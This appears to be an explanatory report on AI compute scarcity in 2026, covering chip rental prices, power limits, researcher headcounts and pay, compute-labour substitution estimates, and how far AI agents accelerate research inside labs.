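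TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. The roughly $55 billion it planned in the spring was a third of its sales, down from around half in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Other companies may have trouble adding the capacity that TSMC doesn't. Elon Musk wants to build a giant chip factory, the Terafab, but it is unlikely to produce anything before 2028 and needs lithography machines, which are also scarce. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects them to be the main limit on AI compute by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

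AI also creates demand for other leading-edge chips. Software agents rely heavily on ordinary processors (CPUs) to coordinate their work. Morgan Stanley estimates that a system running agents needs one CPU for every AI chip, while a system running chatbots needs one for every 12. Some of the wafers that AI chip designers might take from PC makers will therefore go into CPUs for AI data centres.

### Rental prices in 2026

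Reports give different figures for the rise in chip rents because they use different indexes, chips and periods. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports an increase over a full year, while Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reports one over unspecified "recent months". The table lists both with other figures from the year.

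| Chip and contract | Index | Period | Increase | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | October 2025 to March 2026 | 38% | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | Year to autumn 2026 | 60% | Hindustan Times |
| H100, contract not stated | Not named | November 2025 to spring 2026 | About 30% | Hindustan Times |
| Nvidia chips, type not stated | Not named | "Recent months" to April 2026 | About 48% | Broadband Breakfast |
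| H100, contract not stated | Ornn Data | January to October 2026 | 35% | Asianet Newsable |
| B200, contract not stated | Ornn Data | January to October 2026 | 120% | Asianet Newsable |

Figures for H100 rental prices are fairly consistent when compared over the same period. SemiAnalysis put the price at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and a 60% rise from there gives about $2.72. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, almost 30% higher.

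The H100's rent also seems to have risen more slowly after the spring, by about 16% in seven months compared with 38% in the five months to March. The upward pressure on rents seems to have moved to chips with more memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but much more and faster memory, and its rent rose far faster in 2026. A shortage of memory would produce this pattern, especially as more customers run agents that keep long records of their work.

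Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, but in 2026 even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip it tracked rented for between 9% and 143% more than it would have if it had lost value steadily over six years.

Weekly changes in chip rental prices are a poor guide to the trend. In the last week of November, the hourly price of renting a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the price for the closely related B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

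### Rationing customers

AI companies rationed their compute by restricting their services as well as by price. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting the use of its tools at busy times, and in April its service was down for about 30 minutes a day. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, hit their usage caps sooner than they expected. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and moved the compute to other products. On April 20 Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant.

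Sora's closure is weaker evidence than the usage caps, since a company may also drop a product because it is doing badly. But the labs themselves were worried about having too little compute. Albergotti spoke with several of them that spring and kept hearing that they might not have bought enough, either because demand had surprised them or because they had failed to secure chips, power or buildings in time (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

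Smaller customers have had to accept worse terms. Startups could once rent a cluster of AI chips from Amazon without a long commitment. Cloud providers now want multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% of the price upfront, and sometimes a guarantor who will pay if the startup can't. Some planned capacity never arrives. The startup Arcee lost a deal for money and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule, and Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says that suppliers have announced many projects and then cancelled or shrunk them.

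Some of these contracts are precautionary, like the early bookings in the spring, and some startups that overestimated demand have had to resell capacity. Usage caps are stronger evidence of a shortage, because a company that turns away paying customers loses money immediately.

### Chips or electricity?

In 2024 and 2025, many people in the industry saw electricity as the main limit on AI. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that chip production had become a binding constraint. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis likewise said that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction.

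By October, Morgan Stanley's analysts were saying instead that the industry was making more chips than it had places to put them. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that the analysts expect US data-centre developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. Developers face long waits for grid connections and gas turbines, permit delays and a shortage of skilled workers, with top electricians earning $750,000. Half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, and companies that have never built a data centre account for almost half of the planned US capacity.

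Goldman Sachs has a similar forecast. It expects the electricity needs of US data centres to rise from 31 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, but thinks only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 and about 50% of that planned for 2028 will open on time (Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*).

Local opposition causes some of the delays. It blocked or delayed 75 US data center projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026). The research initiative Data Center Watch counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, more than a quarter of the over 90 planned projects have stopped or fallen behind after local protests, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data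 center projects halted or delayed*.

The totals for blocked and delayed projects overstate the lost computing power because they combine cancelled projects with late ones, and a developer that loses one site may build at another. But opposition persists. On November 3 voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers*. Banks now check for local support and permits before they lend, so local opposition can also make a project harder to finance.

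Stocks of unused chips would be a better sign than chip rents of whether the market is short of chips or of powered buildings to put them in, because either shortage raises rents. If buildings were the tighter limit, chips would pile up and cloud companies would order fewer. Amazon, for example, usually buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so construction delays should soon reduce its orders.

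There was little sign of a chip glut by October. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from just over 40% to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and the memory makers reported record profits. Chips, and memory in particular, look like the tighter limit for most of 2026. This evidence is not conclusive, because TSMC makes its wafers months before the chips go into a data centre, so a glut would take time to affect its sales. The banks' forecasts suggest that electricity and construction could be the tighter limit in the United States in 2027 and 2028. Patel disagrees, and said in March that expanding America's power supply would not be a problem. More data centres now generate their own electricity on site, so they don't have to wait for a grid connection, though they still have to wait for turbines.

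The shortage of power could also make the shortage of memory worse. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, suggests that companies waiting for new sites could replace old chips in existing data centres with new ones. Because GB200s do more arithmetic per watt, replacing H100s with them would add more than 70% to a site's computing power without using more electricity. But it would also increase demand for the newest chips and the memory they need.

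### Can supply catch up with demand?

The supply of computing power can grow through better chips as well as new factories. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, a GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests at once as an H200, and Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will serve about 2.2 times as many as a GB300. Each Vera Rubin chip would therefore serve almost 18 times as many requests at once as an H200.

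Most of that gain has already happened, though. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity to run agents as those sold a year earlier, while total capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Real gains may also be smaller than Epoch AI's calculations suggest. When it checked them against an actual AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the calculated output.

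More efficient models could help too. In March Google announced TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, and memory makers' shares briefly fell. The effect on the shortage depends on what users do when AI gets cheaper. Suppose that a model needs $k$ times less compute per token, that its price falls by the same factor, and that use rises by a factor of $k^{\varepsilon}$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly use responds to price. Total demand for compute then changes by a factor of

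$$k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If compute per token falls to a third ($k = 3$), the world needs 42% less compute when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and 73% more when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5.

So far demand has grown despite rapid gains in efficiency. Token use is growing about tenfold a year and serving capacity 3.4-fold. For efficiency alone to close that gap, the compute needed per token would have to fall by about two-thirds every year without attracting any extra use. Epoch AI thinks greater efficiency attracts extra use because it makes new applications affordable. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia says agents call a model many times to finish one task, so the number of people no longer limits demand.

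This doesn't prove that $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Models became more capable as they became cheaper, and people may have used them more because of the added capability. Token counts also treat tokens from small and large models the same, so demand for compute may be growing more slowly than the tenfold figure suggests. But efficiency hasn't ended the shortage yet, and anyone who forecasts that it will has to explain why users would stop finding new uses for cheap tokens.

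The shortage could also end because buyers cut back, and chip suppliers are worried that they will. Since 2024 the five largest builders of data centres have tripled their capital spending to more than $750 billion a year. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, servers, chipmaking tools and cooling equipment have raised theirs by only half, and in 2026 will invest less than a third as much as the five builders. Investors share the suppliers' fears. In late October SK Hynix's shares were more than 50% below their mid-year peak, even though the company had just reported a record profit.

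## How scarce are top AI researchers?

"AI talent" covers several kinds of workers, and a lab may have plenty of one kind but struggle to find another. Research leaders decide which ideas get large amounts of compute. Staff researchers and engineers test those ideas and build the products, and the biggest labs employ thousands of them. Infrastructure engineers keep huge clusters of chips working together, and electricians and other tradespeople build the data centres.

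AI agents have reduced the need for some kinds of this work more than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, while agents do more and more of the coding. Some infrastructure work is also hard to hand over to agents. In the report's November instalment, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

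### Headcounts

The best figures are for Anthropic, which had to disclose them in its prospectus. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI's figures come from press reports. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000. The oldest figures in the table come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, and the September 2025 figure is calculated from Anthropic's growth of about 170% over the next year.

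| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | – |
| September 2025 | about 2,000 | – |
| March 2026 | – | about 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – |
| Planned in March 2026 | – | about 8,000 |

Press figures can be out of date when they appear. Epoch AI warns that a newly reported headcount may be months old. In October 2026, Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) still put OpenAI's headcount at 4,000, below the March figure. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to much larger companies, so company-wide headcounts don't show how large these labs are.

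Many of the new employees work in sales, finance or recruitment. The technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Based on the totals above, Anthropic had about 1,200 technical staff in September 2025 and 3,000 a year later. It multiplied its technical staff by about 2.5 in a year, so it is not facing a general shortage of engineers, at least at the pay it offers.

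Such fast growth leaves a company with few people who have been there long. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That may sound as if people are leaving quickly, but growth alone would produce a similar figure. If headcount grows steadily by a factor $g$ each year and nobody leaves, half the staff have joined since the company was half its present size, so median tenure in years is

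$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

For $g = 2.7$ this comes to 0.7 years, or a little over eight months.

Anthropic has also become choosier about experience. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and about a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Anthropic produced the study and sells the agents it credits with the change. Juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, but the company grew so much that it probably employs about three times as many juniors as it did then.

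### What pay shows

The most famous offers came from Meta in 2025, when it was building a new AI lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered OpenAI staff bonuses of $100 million and that nobody had yet accepted. Altman had an interest in making the offers look extravagant and unsuccessful, but other reports from that year also describe very large sums. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay by an investor in AI startups, mentions packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and, in a few cases, seemingly billions. Meta also bought 49% of Scale, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new lab.

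Ordinary AI researchers earn far less than top ones. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Junior researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek earn a monthly salary of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, paid 14 times a year, which comes to $100,000 to $200,000 annually. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American labs pay about twice as much.

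A $100 million bonus would pay about 285 junior researchers for a year, so Meta could have hired them instead if it had simply been short of researchers. It offered such bonuses because it wanted particular people and didn't think others could replace them.

One person can be worth that much to a lab because research decisions affect how well it uses its compute. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If a research leader's choices made that compute 2% more productive, that leader would be worth $160 million a year to the company, and more as its compute budget grew. Pay for research leaders can therefore rise even when the supply of researchers keeps up with demand. Labs may also pay more to hire from a rival because the researcher brings knowledge of its methods, even though such hiring doesn't increase the total number of researchers.

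If researchers in general were scarce, pay should rise at every level. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary offer some support for this. It employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Staff numbers doubled that year, and Infobae calculates that the average package also roughly doubled, from $1.47 million to $3.1 million. Because both staff numbers and pay rose, the company's demand for staff has clearly grown.

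The average is misleading, though, because only £87.4 million of the total was wages and £167.8 million was share awards, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that the share figure is an accounting cost, not money staff received. A few highly paid researchers probably raise the average a lot, and the office also employs salespeople and lobbyists. Pay for the most senior researchers has risen 50% since 2022, according to Infobae, while the rent on an H100 chip rose 60% in the year to autumn 2026.

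Shares also give staff a reason to stay. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper. Almost half of that value was in options that staff could not yet exercise and could lose by leaving. This incentive will weaken as the options vest and staff can sell their shares. Under the prospectus, eligible employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and can sell another 35% once the company reports its 2026 results. People who are already rich may care more about what they can work on, which in AI research depends heavily on compute.

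### Noam Shazeer's two departures from Google

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, he left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release Meena, a chatbot he had built. He then co-founded Character.AI, whose chatbots drew more than 20 million monthly users at their peak.

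In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. A main purpose was to rehire Noam Shazeer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of the startup and made between $750 million and $1 billion from the deal. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that Google also got his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, and part of the research team. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

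Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, he left for OpenAI. He now leads its research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut helped drive Shazeer away. In public he called leaving a difficult decision and praised his colleagues. OpenAI was also offering him an important job and preparing to list its shares, but he had already made a fortune from the 2024 deal, so money was probably not the main attraction.

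Others at Google were unhappy about compute too. Hindustan Times reports that Google's researchers are fiercely divided over which projects should get chips, and that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he favours. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind and OpenAI had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. But a researcher's work depends on how much compute their team gets, so a researcher can gain compute by moving between labs with similar amounts. A lab with plenty of chips can therefore lose a research leader by giving those chips to someone else's project.

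Dean has also left Google and co-founded a new lab, Discovery Loop. One of its investors, Radical Ventures, has a team that finds chips for the companies it backs. The team sometimes approaches suppliers before the firm has decided to invest. Even famous founders now seem to need help getting compute.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If they considered these losses equally bad, losing a given percentage of compute would hurt a team more than losing the same percentage of its people. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that compute was at least as scarce as staff.

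### From a talent shortage to a compute shortage

Sequoia argued in 2025 that compute had become more abundant and talent was the new bottleneck. Talk of ever-larger pretraining runs had faded, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that "pre-training as we know it will end." New labs such as Sutskever's SSI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek presented their people rather than computing power as their main advantage. Sequoia concluded that further progress needed breakthroughs that only exceptional researchers could provide, so large clusters were no longer enough.

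In 2025, Meta was trying to hire researchers from its rivals. By 2026, the labs were short of chips, and Amodei phoned Wang at Meta to ask for computing capacity for Anthropic. Meta decided not to provide any for the time being. Anthropic got some from Elon Musk instead, after Tom Brown, one of its co-founders, visited him to negotiate.

Researchers were still scarce, but the biggest change was the rise in customers' demand for compute. Sequoia put revenue from all AI coding products at about $3 billion a year in 2025, but the success of Claude Code then surprised even Anthropic. In the year to September 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about 13-fold while its headcount rose 2.7-fold. Meeting that demand takes far more chips but not many more researchers, and the chips come from the same pool that researchers use for experiments.

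Sequoia was right that breakthroughs matter, but talent and compute are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, two of the companies with the most compute. It also thinks that labs with more compute probably have the best researchers. Greg Brockman says OpenAI has been short of compute for years, so compute may also have been less abundant in 2025 than Sequoia thought.

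If compute becomes plentiful again, good research ideas could once more be the scarcer input. Compute and top researchers make each other more useful, so labs can compete hard for these researchers even while chips are the main constraint.

### Where new researchers come from

The wider pool of trained people is large compared with the labs' staff. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, identified by their research papers, models and other published work. Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical staff would be less than 1.5% of that number. About 42% of the US group have a PhD and another 34% have a master's degree, so the number of new PhDs that universities produce only partly limits supply.

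Experience training frontier models is much harder to get, because it requires access to a frontier lab's compute. Universities can teach the theory but now train very few leading models, so most people must learn this work inside a company. If other labs follow Anthropic in hiring fewer junior researchers, experienced researchers could become scarcer in a few years, even if there are plenty of graduates.

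The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. Arrivals still outnumber departures, but the difference fell from a peak of about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. The net gain for 2025 was about 310 people, or 0.14% of the American pool. Part of the latest fall may be a delay in the data, because people who have just moved may not yet have published anything from their new address.

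Stanford HAI mentions immigration policy and where companies invest and hire as relevant to these movements, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The frontier labs can probably cope with lower migration for some time, because they need only a small share of the people already in the country. Universities and startups can't match the labs' pay, so they are likely to feel a shortage first.

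The migration data leave out China, which is a serious gap. China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that higher pay is part of the reason. If more Chinese researchers stayed in China or returned, American labs would lose an important source of researchers, and Chinese labs would gain people without having to match American pay.

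Labs also lose people over safety. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's safety leaders resigned, calling the company's culture "broken" and saying that AI companies were not being careful enough. Such departures can have a large effect because the field is small. In March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff switched to it. People new to the work may lack the experience of those who left.

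## Can researchers, compute and AI systems replace one another?

A lab that is short of chips might try to keep up by hiring more researchers or running more AI agents. This works only if labour can replace compute. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

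$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is the lab's research effort, $K$ is its compute for experiments, $L$ is its research labour (human or AI), and $\gamma$ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how much a lab changes its mix of inputs when their prices change. If $\sigma$ is 2 and wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

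If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, adding labour raises output without limit, even if compute never grows. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, adding labour brings output closer to a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

### Ten times the labour, the same compute

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, the two have equal weight ($\gamma = 0.5$), and labour then grows tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, both exponents in the formula are −1 and research effort becomes

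$$F = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

The lab has ten times the labour but does only 1.8 times as much research. Another tenfold increase in labour would bring research to just under the ceiling of 2 times the original amount. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
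| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

An elasticity below 1 doesn't necessarily mean compute will stop progress soon. At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that a lab might not notice it for many years.

More research effort also doesn't produce a proportional increase in progress. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers duplicating each other's work and for good ideas becoming harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

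### One dataset, two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, wages from company accounts, job postings and salary websites, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed with the ratio of wages $w$ to the price of compute $r$:

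$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = c + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. In a second version, they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, so a lab needed more compute for each experiment as its models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

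The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute over the decade. If the relevant price is that of compute, this suggests that labs were using compute in place of researchers. If it is the price of a frontier experiment, the same spending suggests that labs had to buy experiments despite the higher price.

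The second estimate also has a serious data problem. Labs didn't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every lab in every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

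The first estimate uses better data but is less stable. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute, which would make the inputs weak complements. Controlling for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, although the answer should have changed little if raw compute were the right measure.

Whitfill and Wu have since joined a larger team that calls these findings inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

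Managers might struggle to answer precisely enough to distinguish a low elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) from a high one. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 47% when it is 2.58. The difference becomes obvious only when one input changes much more than the other, so labs with far less compute than their rivals provide a useful test.

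### Can skill make up for missing chips?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* recounts that researchers at Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, were shocked by a joking estimate that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI considered three ways for labs with less compute to catch up: having better ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, and training on the output of the leaders' models. A shortage of chips pushes labs to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas, including the transformer, improve efficiency more in larger runs. The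 labs with the most compute therefore have an advantage in both finding new methods and using them.

Researchers can copy a new method quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is a guess. But the leading labs can copy too, especially when their rivals publish their models. A lab that copies a method then has to train a new model with it, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

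Training on a stronger model's output is the only one of the three methods that clearly helps poorer labs more than richer ones. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

Yet models from compute-poor labs are only a few months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) matches each open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed version of a benchmark index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 about three months earlier.

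A large gap in compute can produce a short delay because the frontier moves so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Together these make the leaders' effective compute grow by a factor $g$ of 12 to 50 a year. If a lab has a tenth of the leaders' compute and is otherwise equally efficient, its delay in years is

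$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

This comes to 7 to 11 months. The actual delay of about three months corresponds to only a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gap in effective compute. On these rough numbers, the followers make up a factor of four or five of the tenfold gap, which fits Epoch AI's guess. They remain behind because the leaders keep advancing during those three months.

The size of the delay depends on the measure. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated it at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its release, trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on a newer benchmark index. But these comparisons use public models, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR identified three models that Anthropic finished training between July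 and October 2026 and had not released by early November (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

Open-weight models are also an imperfect sample of compute-poor labs, since Amazon, which has enormous amounts of compute, released one too. That model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so skill and strategy clearly matter as well.

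Some labs do well with far fewer chips than their rivals, but this doesn't show that researchers can replace chips across the whole industry. These labs are efficient partly because they use the results of experiments that richer labs paid for. If every lab had a tenth of its present compute, there would be fewer discoveries to copy and weaker models to learn from.

### AI systems as researchers

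AI agents could increase research labour far more than hiring can. They already write much of the code, so their value increasingly depends on whether they can also choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In an example task not used in the test, the agent has to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy collection of 5 billion in nine languages.

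The person or AI model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models' results on each task with the best human attempt on that task.

They measured how much compute a model needed to reach the same score as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), roughly as if it had needed 17 hours of experiments to match the expert's 40. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

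Progress on the same tests looks slower when measured by the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used. That quality doubled only about every 14.6 months, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that this had sped up. Recent models mostly reach a good answer sooner, which is still valuable to a lab with more ideas than it has chips to test.

The tasks were also easier than frontier research because both people and models could check their progress against a reliable score that took only minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of that effect, and the experts the model was compared with could still see the score.

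None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did the experts' submissions, so this may reflect the limits of 40-hour tasks as much as those of AI. In the best human attempts, the experts measured random variation at the start and ignored any improvement too small to stand out from it, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

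TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic tests part of that skill with TASTE, a set of 92 choices between proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### How much faster is research inside the labs?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

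Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because agents can write a lot of code that adds little. Staff estimates have similar problems. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff put their productivity with the company's best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considers the poll answers very weak evidence.

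A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

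This suggests that labs can speed up research substantially without growing their training compute any faster. It doesn't show that AI labour can replace compute, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout.

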